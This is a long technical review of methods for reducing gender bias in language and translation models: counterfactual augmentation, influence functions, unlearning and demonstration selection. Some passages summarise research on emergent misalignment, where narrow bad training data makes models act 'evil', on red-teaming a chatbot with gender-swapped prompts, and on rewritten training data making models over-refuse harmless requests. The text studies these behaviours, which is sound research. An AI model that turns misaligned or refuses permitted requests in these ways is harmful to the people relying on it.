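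To test the theory, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews in which they had replaced some words with random ones. Replacing the words that people had marked as reasons for the label lowered accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the other words instead, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp. This fits the idea that the other words contain shortcuts that work only for films.

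Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, accept that ideal edits would work, but argue that real ones change too few of the relevant features. If every edit changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to rely only on verbs and miss a change from "two" to "three". In their version of the linear model, the relevant features that nobody edits look like shortcuts, so the model learns to give them less weight. Under simplifying assumptions, augmentation does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

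They found the same effect in RoBERTa models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on tests of that kind of edit but 55.0% on edits involving negation. Models trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 74.9% and 69.3% on the same two tests. Using more kinds of edit improved results on new types of text, even with the same number of examples. But collecting more edited examples helped only up to about 2,000, after which ordinary data did better. The human editors also tended to use words like "not" to create contradictions, so the edited data strengthened an existing shortcut, which was to predict a contradiction whenever those words appeared.

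This is a reason to be careful with gender swaps in translation. In Saunders and Byrne's 388 fine-tuning sentences, the only gender cue in the English is "his" or "her". If Joshi and He are right, a model trained on such sentences might get better at using pronouns to determine gender but rely less on names or words like "mother". WinoMT would not reveal this, because its cues are all pronouns.

### Letting models write the counterfactuals

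Word lists also miss the subtler ways a text suggests someone's gender. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, try to capture these by changing a model's internal representation of a text. They convert a short biography into a vector, shift the vector to resemble those of biographies about the other gender, and use a second model to turn it back into text. They call the results string counterfactuals.

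They then trained a classifier to identify people's professions from their biographies. The gender gap below is how much the classifier's success rate differs between men and women, averaged over 28 professions. MiMiC matches the mean and spread of one gender's vectors to the other's, and MiMiC+ moves them further in the same direction.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 14.3 |
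| Biographies with gender words removed | 85.3% | 11.2 |
| Originals plus MiMiC counterfactuals | 86.1% | 12.1 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ counterfactuals | 85.8% | 10.6 |

Only MiMiC+ did better than deleting the gender words, and the paper's table doesn't include ordinary CDA. The new texts also contain stereotypes. When the method turned a male lawyer into a woman, it gave her a practice in family law and child custody, and it often replaced "Dr." with "Ms" in female versions of doctors. These examples might even help a classifier by teaching it that texts with stereotypically feminine content can still be about lawyers, but they could teach the stereotype to a model that generates text. The method also doesn't diagnose the classifier, because the vectors come from a different model.

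FairFlow, the system by Tokpo and Calders, stays closer to the original text. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he". The system uses BERT's representations to find other gendered words and their counterparts, swaps them, and replaces any word that looks out of place. It then trains another model on the corrected pairs to write counterfactuals directly. In a biography of a beauty queen, ordinary word swapping produced text about a man who had won "Miss Earth" and was among the world's "most beautiful boys". FairFlow changed these phrases to "Mr Earth" and "most handsome boys". The result is more fluent, but it still doesn't describe a real person.

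The fully automatic version of FairFlow was no fairer than word swapping, despite its fluency. On biographies, the gap between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions fell from 0.133 without augmentation to 0.055 with word swapping and 0.057 with FairFlow. On toxic comments, it fell from 0.120 to 0.010 with word swapping and 0.040 with FairFlow. A version with a handmade word list had the smallest gaps, 0.044 on biographies and 0.005 on toxic comments, so correcting the errors seems to help but finding the word pairs automatically does not.

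### Recent tests, including generative models

In the *FairLangProc* paper, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks with and without CDA. Average performance was 77.5 with CDA and 77.4 without. A measure of how strongly the model associated men with mathematics and women with the arts fell from 0.244 to 0.127 on average. But most of that drop came from one task, and the association grew stronger on three others, including one using film reviews, where it rose from 0.149 to 0.309. The researchers suggest that CDA can fail when the training data has too few gendered sentences.

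The models in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) include three that generate text, GPT-2, T5 and Llama-3.2-1B, all very small by current standards. The paper's method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words in each sentence and then has a larger model rewrite the sentence with more context. It then filters the results using a diagnostic signal called semantic entropy, which measures how uncertain the model being debiased is about a sentence's meaning. To calculate it, the program samples several rephrasings, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. It discards the 30% of counterfactuals with the highest entropy.

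The stereotype score below is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Model | Training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 |
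| BERT | None | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT | CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 |

Plain CDA clearly damaged both models' general ability, and Context-CDA avoided most of the damage while reducing the stereotype score slightly more. It is less clear that the diagnostic signal caused the improvement. Parihar and colleagues compared discarding 20%, 30% and 40% of the counterfactuals, but they report no results for keeping all the rewritten sentences or discarding 30% at random, so the rewriting alone might explain the improvement. The scores also come from the probabilities that the models assign to prepared sentences, so they don't measure how the models portray men and women in text they generate.

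The filter might discard a counterfactual that ranking by GE score would keep, because a model may be uncertain about a well-written sentence if it describes something unusual in the training data, such as a female mechanic. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove valuable examples. Comparing the two rankings on the same counterfactuals would show how often they conflict in this way.

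## Tracing bias to training examples with influence functions

Input attribution shows which words in a sentence contributed to a model's output, and the GE score shows how much the output changes after a gender swap. Neither identifies the training examples that made the model biased. Training data attribution is the search for those examples. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure its bias, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result of each run from the existing model. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to machine learning in 2017. The experiments below concern word embeddings, classifiers and English language models, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the approach would work for a translation system that gets a mechanic's gender wrong.

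### Estimating the effect of one example

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on example z. At the minimum, the average gradient of the loss is zero, because the examples pull the parameters in different directions and the pulls cancel out. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where

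(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small change in the parameters would noticeably raise the average loss on the other examples, so a single example can't move the parameters far.

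Removing z means changing its weight by −1/n, which moves the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying by the gradient of a bias measure B turns this into a change in bias:

change in bias ≈ (1/n) ∇B(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

B can be any measure that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the difference between the probabilities of "mecánico" and "mecánica". WinoMT accuracy would not work, because it only counts right and wrong answers.

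Suppose a model has a single parameter and 1,000 training examples. The gradient of the bias is 0.4, the gradient of one example's loss is 3, and the Hessian is 2. The example's loss increases with the parameter, so training on it pushes the parameter down. Removing it would raise the parameter by an estimated 3 / 2 / 1,000 = 0.0015, and so raise the bias by 0.4 × 0.0015 = 0.0006. The example was counteracting the bias, as a sentence about a female mechanic might.

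One can check this estimate against the exact change when the parameter is the average of 1,000 numbers and the loss is the squared distance from each number. The Hessian is then 2, and an example with a gradient of 3 is a number 1.5 below the average. Removing it raises the average by 1.5/999, or 0.0015015, which is almost the same as the estimate of 0.0015. The estimate is less accurate when many examples are removed. Removing 500 such numbers would raise the average by 1.5, twice the 0.75 from adding the individual estimates.

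The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss has upward curvature in every direction, but neither is usually true of large neural networks. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters also has a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. One common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers of the model as independent.

### The newspaper articles behind a gender association

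The clearest success of influence functions in tracing gender bias is with a much simpler kind of model, GloVe, which learns a vector for each word from counts of how often words occur near each other. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) trained GloVe on about 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007.

Their bias measure uses eight science words, eight arts words, eight male words and eight female words. The association of "physics", for example, is its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. The final score, called the effect size, is

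(average association of science words − average association of arts words) / standard deviation over all 16.

A positive score means that science words are closer to the male words than arts words are. The newspaper embeddings scored 1.14.

The full Hessian for this model would have about 86 million rows. Brunet and colleagues held every parameter fixed except the word vectors, which splits the Hessian into a separate 200-by-200 block for each word. Since the bias measure uses only 32 words, they had to estimate new vectors for at most 32 words per article.

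They then removed groups of articles and retrained the embeddings to check the estimates. Removing the 1,000 articles estimated to contribute most to the bias, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association. The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the retraining results (r² = 0.995), although they understated the change when the association reversed. Removing 10,000 random articles made no significant difference in any of six attempts.

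Influence functions also did better than simple counting. As a baseline, Brunet and colleagues measured how much more often pairs of words occurred together than one would expect by chance, and looked for the documents that most affected the bias in those counts. They compared the two methods on the Simple English Wikipedia:

| Documents removed | Fall in bias, chosen by counting | Fall in bias, chosen by influence |
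|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 40% |
| 30 | 23% | 57% |
| 100 | 50% | 147% |
| 300 | 67% | 187% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the association reversed.

A human reader can see why most of the 50 newspaper articles with the largest effects influenced the bias. Those that increased it include obituaries of male astronomers and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. One that reduced it is titled "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words, only synonyms, so a search for those words would have missed them.

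However, the list also shows a weakness in the bias measure. Many of the articles are about astronomy or contain "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their groups. A rare word's vector depends on few articles, so removing some of them can change it a lot, and the effect size weights rare and common words equally. The reversal therefore partly reflects the measure's fragility and doesn't show that 1,000 articles caused most of the newspaper's gender bias.

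Brunet and colleagues also found that removing 10,000 articles chosen for GloVe lowered the effect size in word2vec, another embedding method, from 1.35 to 0.11. So the result doesn't depend on GloVe, but the test used the same rare words. WinoMT might have a similar problem, since it gives each of its 40 occupations about equal weight no matter how rare the word is in a system's training data.

### Unlearning without retraining

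Once influence functions have identified the harmful examples, the same formula can be used to alter the model directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, start with pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute, such as gender. Their bias measure is the average difference between the model's predictions for the two:

B = average of |f(c) − f(c′)|.

Here c is an input, c′ is its counterfactual, and f is the predicted probability. A training example is harmful if removing it would lower B and helpful if removing it would raise B. Instead of retraining without the harmful examples, the method shifts the parameters by the amount that influence theory predicts for their removal. The paper's formula for influence on B omits both the absolute value and a minus sign that appears in the more general formula, so anyone who reimplements the method should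 check the signs on a few known cases.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions on a simple digit classifier that had learned to rely on colour, because nearly all the training images of a digit were the same colour:

| What the model unlearns | Accuracy | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.2% | 0.374 | – |
| Harmful training examples | 90.7% | 0.118 | 36.9 s |
| Harmful examples, with counterexamples put in their place | 91.2% | 0.102 | 39.6 s |
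| The difference within counterfactual pairs from a separate dataset | 90.4% | 0.105 | 0.06 s |

Adding counterexamples improved both scores slightly compared with removal alone. The version with separate pairs did almost as well in a fraction of the time, but it doesn't trace anything to the training data. It needs only a small set of counterfactual pairs and access to the model.

Chen and colleagues also used that version for language models. They took sentence pairs from the CrowS-Pairs dataset, in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other, and updated only the last layer of BERT and GPT-2. The results below use the same kind of scores as the Context-CDA experiments. A stereotype score of 50 is ideal, and a higher language score is better.

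| Model and type of bias | Stereotype score: original | With CDA | After unlearning | Language score: original | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 60.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| BERT, race | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| BERT, religion | 59.7 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2, gender | 62.7 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2, race | 58.9 | 57.3 | 60.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
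| GPT-2, religion | 63.3 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 91.0 | 86.1 |

Unlearning reduced gender bias in both models without lowering the language score, and it did better than CDA. But the advantage over CDA may not be reliable, because CDA made GPT-2 slightly more stereotypical in this comparison and clearly less stereotypical in the experiments by Parihar and colleagues. Other methods did better than unlearning. For example, INLP, which removes directions associated with bias from a model's internal representations, gave GPT-2 a gender score of 60.2 and a language score of 91.6.

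Race bias in GPT-2 got worse. The two scores after unlearning are identical for gender and race to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. These results don't show whether influence functions can find the training examples that made BERT or GPT-2 biased, because the experiment never ranked any of the models' training examples.

### Tracing a concept instead of a test sentence

In a language model, the training examples with the most influence on a test sentence often just share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by tracing a concept inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers.

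Researchers commonly find such a direction with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a property, such as whether a mechanic is a woman, from the activations alone, and its weights give the direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large set. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to something people can recognise, such as legal language.

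If v is the direction and a(x) is the list of activations for a test text x, the strength of the concept is f_v(x) = vᵀa(x). The influence of a training example z on the concept is

I_v(z) = ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is the earlier formula without the division by n, with the strength of the concept in place of the bias measure.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Their four datasets contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths solutions, though half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on traits such as "evil", removed those at one end of the ranking, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on the rest. Another model then rated the trained models' answers.

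For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence separated harmful examples from harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. One test answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity verification and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

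Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161, and neither figure includes computing the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues therefore tried two approximations that need no gradients. Vector Filter measures how strongly the concept is active in a training example, and took 57 seconds. Projection Difference also subtracts the concept's strength in the answer the model would have given on its own, and took 142 seconds. Both worked well when the training data resembled the test, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the faulty maths solutions as a source of "evil" behaviour.

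Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, did best on real data. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

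Kowal and colleagues did not test gender bias. A developer could train a probe to detect the gender of a person named by an occupation, then look for the training examples that push the model's representation towards male. But the model also needs to represent gender correctly. Removing every example that makes a mechanic seem male would also remove correct translations of "he", so the probe would have to detect the unsupported assumption that a mechanic is male, rather than gender in general.

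### How well simpler filters do

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark for filtering toxic and biased data to compare attribution methods with simpler ones. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and trained models on the mixture. Each method then had to use a few other unsafe examples as a guide to rank the hidden ones first.

In a harder version, they added conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. These look like the unsafe examples but teach the model to behave safely. The score below, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one. The first three rows are for Llama-3.2-1B:

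| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS, which compares training gradients | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Comparing the model's internal representations of two texts beat both attribution methods, even though it needs no gradients. With Llama 3.1-8B, it scored 0.989 without refusals and 0.585 with them, while EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run. The safety classifier lost almost no accuracy when Jiao and colleagues added the refusals. Attribution was still useful, since removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining made the models safer.

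In this benchmark, "bias" includes unsafe text, such as an explanation of how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened, rather than associations between jobs and genders. A classifier can recognise such text from a single example. Gender bias can come from thousands of sentences like one in which a mechanic finishes his work, with few about women, even though each sentence is unobjectionable on its own. Safety classifiers would therefore be of little use for finding gender bias, and a fairer baseline would count how often each occupation appears with "he" and "she".

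The drop in scores still matters for gender bias, because an attribution method that relies on surface similarity could remove the sentences that counteract the bias. "The mechanic finished her work" looks even more like its stereotypical counterpart than a refusal looks like an unsafe answer.

### Errors from the course of training

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they can underestimate the effect an example had earlier in training. If the finished model translates a training sentence about a male mechanic almost perfectly, the gradient of the loss on that sentence is close to zero, and so is the sentence's estimated influence, even if the model learned its masculine default from many such sentences.

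Trajectory-based methods address this by following an example's effect from the training step at which the model saw it. The estimated effect of leaving it out of that step on the loss V for a test example is

η ∇V(θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇L(z),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, θ_T stands for the final parameters, and the product runs over all later steps. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a Hessian of 2, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.8, so only about a tenth of it remains after ten steps.

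Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that a mismatch in the training algorithm causes much of the error in these estimates. The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters in proportion to the current gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the true effects, which they measured by repeating the training with one example left out of one step. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the examples in exactly the right order:

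| Model | Learning rate | Correlation, SGD formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right algorithm helped a lot, but the ranking for Llama was still poor at the higher learning rate. In smaller image models, Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the model saw the example. Estimates are therefore least reliable for examples seen early in a long training run.

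The largest model in these tests has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the translation models that Manna and colleagues studied. The tests also measured effects on the loss, not on bias. A bias measure that subtracts two similar probabilities might be harder to predict, because small errors in either one could be large relative to the difference.

### Deleting examples or rewriting them

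Even with a correct influence estimate, a developer may not know what to do with an example. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that removing data, changing its weight and replacing it are separate interventions, and that evidence about one doesn't apply to another. They describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising only the toxic passages, about 2% of the words and word pieces, cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

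In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same training examples. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming to make them decline unanswerable questions more often. For each model, they ranked the training data with influence functions and selected 2.5% from either end. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with polite refusals to guess had a strong effect, larger than that of rewriting random examples.

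They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. On one test, the model scored 0.792 after ordinary fine-tuning, where a higher score means safer behaviour:

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the answer as a refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
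| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

The score fell slightly when Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of examples predicted to strengthen refusal, and also when they deleted those predicted to weaken it. Both changes should have raised the score if the influence estimates were a good guide to reweighting. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked, so influence functions found examples worth changing, even though they failed to predict the effect of deleting them.

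Rewriting also made the model refuse too many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its score on a test of such requests fell from 0.516 to as low as 0.252. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't make it less biased. Scores on a question-answering test of social bias hardly changed, from 0.368 before rewriting to 0.365 and 0.371 after the two influence-guided rewrites.

Luo and colleagues also compared influence functions with a way of choosing examples that takes less compute. They selected the training questions that most strongly activated a direction for unanswerability inside the model, much as Vector Filter does. Rewriting the answers to these questions as refusals to guess helped much less, probably because many were already refusals. Influence functions found more questions that the model should have declined but had learned to answer.

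In translation, the equivalent would be to correct "el mecánico" to "la mecánica" wherever the English has "she". But most training sentences about mechanics are about men and already translated correctly, so changing only the Spanish in them would introduce errors. A developer would have to change the English pronoun too, which would make this counterfactual data substitution on sentences chosen with influence functions.

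### Removing stereotypes or adding counterexamples

Removing stereotypical examples and adding counter-stereotypical ones can both balance a training set, but the resulting datasets can be very different. If a training set has 96 sentences about male mechanics and 4 about female ones, removing 92 of the sentences about men leaves only 8 from which the model can learn the word "mechanic". Adding 92 sentences about women keeps all the existing data but requires 92 more correct translations.

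The influence formula applies to small additions as well as removals, with the sign reversed for additions. In the one-parameter case, adding a second copy of the example would lower the bias by about 0.0006. A developer could therefore score gender-swapped sentences before training on any of them and add only those with the largest predicted reduction in bias. Unlike the GE score, this would account for how training on a sentence affects the rest of the model, but it would require far more computation. Matlin and colleagues argue that such comparisons should give both methods the same total budget, including the computation spent on attribution. Counting pronouns would leave nearly all of that budget for translating more sentences.

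Influence estimates are also limited when text is added. GloVe uses the logarithm of how often two words occur together, which is undefined when the count is zero. Brunet and colleagues therefore couldn't use the gradient of the bias to study new text that pairs two words, such as "hers" and "astronomy", if they had never occurred together in the original collection. A translation model's formula doesn't have this problem, but the estimate still describes only small changes around the current parameters. It may be unreliable for a model like Llama 2, which never produced "la meccanica" in the tests by Manna and colleagues and might need many examples before it began to use the word.

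## Instructions, preambles and other rules for choosing demonstrations

Influence functions require a model's training data as well as its weights. Most people who use a language model have neither, but they can change the prompt. Some prompts ask the model to avoid bias. Others add sentences or demonstrations chosen from a list, by the groups they mention, or by how the model responds to them. Only the first study below concerns translation. The others use English tasks, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to or predicting someone's income, and most of their models date from 2022 to 2024.

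### Asking for an unbiased translation

*The power of Prompts* (Sant, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) tested seven prompts for translating WinoMT into Catalan and Spanish with Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023. Every prompt contained five translated examples. The baseline's examples came from FLoRes-200, a general collection of sentences in which gender rarely matters.

| Contents of the prompt | Catalan accuracy | Catalan ΔG | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔG |
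|---|---|---|---|---|
| General examples | 46.4% | 25.9 | 53.3% | 23.7 |
| Examples with gendered words, from TED talks | 46.9% | 21.2 | 49.9% | 27.3 |
| TED examples and an explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 19.3 | 50.6% | 23.9 |
| Invented counter-stereotypical examples | 46.6% | 15.6 | 49.8% | 24.3 |
| Invented examples with detailed reasoning ("agent") | 55.2% | 9.1 | 60.6% | 12.9 |
| Invented examples with detailed reasoning ("human entity") | 54.5% | 9.9 | 59.5% | 14.1 |
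| Invented examples with short reasoning | 58.8% | 8.4 | 65.0% | 9.7 |

Adding the explanation of gender bias to the TED examples left Catalan accuracy unchanged and raised Spanish accuracy by only 0.7 points. The invented examples did no better on their own, although they had the same structure as WinoMT sentences and included more women in counter-stereotypical roles. In Spanish, accuracy was 3.5 points lower with them than with the general examples. This is consistent with the gain that Attanasio and colleagues found from four random demonstrations, because their comparison was with a prompt that had no examples.

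Accuracy rose substantially only when the examples included reasoning steps before the translation, possibly because the model then works out whom "she" refers to before choosing between "el" and "la". Short reasoning, written with arrows and brief notes, worked better than detailed instructions. It also lowered ΔS, from 33.1 to 27.8 in Catalan and from 32.0 to 22.1 in Spanish. But Sant and colleagues combined the reasoning only with their invented, counter-stereotypical examples, so general examples with the same reasoning might have worked as well.

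They found the best prompt by trial and error on WinoMT, so its scores there are probably slightly inflated. Gains of about 12 points are too large to be mostly luck, though, and the prompt also reduced bias on two other test sets. But its accuracy in Spanish was 65.0%, below Google Translate (70.9%) and the conventional translation model NLLB-200 (67.2%).

The best prompt slightly lowered general translation quality. BLEU fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points in Catalan and by 0.2 to 1.1 in Spanish, depending on which half of FLoRes-200 was used for testing. COMET fell by 0.011 to 0.018. Part of this loss may be unrelated to gender, because the baseline prompt contained examples from the same collection as the quality test and the best prompt did not.

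### Preambles built from labour statistics

A preamble is text placed before the task that doesn't demonstrate how to do it. *In-Contextual Gender Bias Suppression for Large Language Models* (Oba, Kaneko and Bollegala, 2023) used US statistics to write preambles that pair names with jobs mostly held by another gender, such as "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist." It also tried neutral descriptions, like "Dental hygienists ensure oral health."

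They generated 200 preambles of each type and used those with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Perplexity depends on the model but doesn't measure its bias. The preambles chosen this way achieved their best results with three or fewer, whereas randomly chosen ones needed more. This is surprising because choosing by low perplexity favours the counter-stereotypical sentences that are most predictable to the model, and these might be expected to teach it least.

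The test consisted of 262 pairs of English sentences from CrowS-Pairs. For a stereotypical sentence s and its counterpart a, the score was

RBS = average of log [P(s) / P(a)].

P is the probability the model gives a sentence, so a score of 0 means no average preference. The preambles lowered the score for three models that are now old, MPT-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B. Counter-stereotypical preambles lowered it more than neutral descriptions did. An instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes lowered it less, which is unsurprising because these versions of the models had not been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy fell by 0 to 7 percentage points on 100 questions from each of two reasoning tests, so the largest drop was seven questions.

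However, a lower score isn't always better, because a preamble can replace one gender preference with another. Oba and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a highly skilled male engineer and a copy about a woman. A single preamble about a woman who became a firefighter changed Llama 2's score for the pair by −375.9%. If the model originally preferred the man, it now preferred the woman almost three times as strongly.

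This kind of overcorrection can cause errors when the text contains a gender cue. *DR.GAP* tested two such preambles, one about a female mechanical engineer and one about a male preschool teacher. In one test sentence, an engineer tells a client that "she" must pay on time. With the preambles, the model linked "she" to the engineer instead of the client. It had apparently learned to associate women with engineering rather than to identify who owed the money. A translator that made this mistake would use a feminine form for the wrong person.

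The preambles widened the accuracy gap on WinoBias (presumably between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences) in four of the six models tested. For GPT-3.5, it grew from 33.5 to 49.9 points. These figures come from researchers promoting a competing method and don't show whether the models became more stereotypical or overcorrected. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a preamble that works on CrowS-Pairs will also help with pronouns.

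### Similar, balanced or mostly female examples

Demonstrations can also be chosen by their content without first testing the model. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023) compared several such rules on 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2. The tasks were to identify people's occupations from their biographies, detect offensive posts and judge the sentiment of tweets. Each prompt had either ten demonstrations or none.

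Fairness here is 100 minus the largest difference in recall between groups, in percentage points. For example, if a model identifies 80% of female dentists and 90% of male dentists, the difference is 10 and the score is 90. These are averages over the models:

| Demonstrations | F1, occupations | Fairness by gender, occupations | Fairness by race, offensive posts | Fairness by dialect, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
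| None | 38.8 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 96.6 |
| Random | 66.0 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 97.1 |
| Most similar to the test text | 62.3 | 90.8 | 77.5 | 97.7 |
| As varied as possible | 66.1 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 96.7 |
| From the same group as the test text | 65.8 | 89.2 | 80.0 | 94.6 |
| Representative of the groups | 64.4 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 96.8 |

No rule was the fairest on every task. Prompts without examples did well on fairness partly because the models performed poorly for everyone. Averaged over the three tasks, representative demonstrations scored 89.5 on fairness and similar ones 88.7, so these figures don't clearly support Aguirre and colleagues' conclusion that similarity is the best option on average.

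Differences between models are a bigger obstacle to finding a general rule. On offensive posts, choosing similar demonstrations gave Flan-UL2 its best fairness score, 85.6, but gave GPT-3.5 its worst, 73.8. The rules in this study used only the texts and group labels, so their poor reliability is not evidence against methods that choose demonstrations by measuring a particular model, and may even support testing each model separately.

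Another rule is to include more examples from the group that the model treats less favourably. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (Hu, Liu and Du, 2024) tested this by having GPT-3.5 predict from US census records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without demonstrations, the model predicted a high income for women only 41% as often as for men. This ratio rose to 65% with equal numbers of men and women in the demonstrations, and to 68% with only women. Accuracy rose from 68.6% without demonstrations to 73.1% and 73.3%, respectively. Most of the improvement thus came from adding demonstrations, not from the share of women in them.

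In a second experiment that better isolated the effect of gender, Hu and colleagues took one set of demonstrations about women and changed only the recorded gender to male. The ratio of high-income predictions for women to those for men fell from 71% to 59%, while accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.2%. Changing the recorded gender from male to female in a set about men raised the ratio from 51% to 59% and slightly lowered accuracy. So the gender label mattered, at least for those two sets. In translation, an all-female prompt might counteract the masculine default in the same way, but it would omit the contrast between "he" and "she".

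### Questions that provoke different answers

Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Red Teaming*, chose demonstrations by how differently a chatbot responded to men and women. They measured this with the sentiment gap,

r(x) = |S(y) − S(ŷ)|,

where y is the response to a sentence x, ŷ is the response to its gender-swapped copy, and S is a score for how positive a response sounds. They trained a small language model, GPT-2-Medium, to write sentences with large gaps. For example, Alpaca disagreed when asked "Isn't it great that the lady always gets paid less than the guys?" but agreed when the underpaid person was a man.

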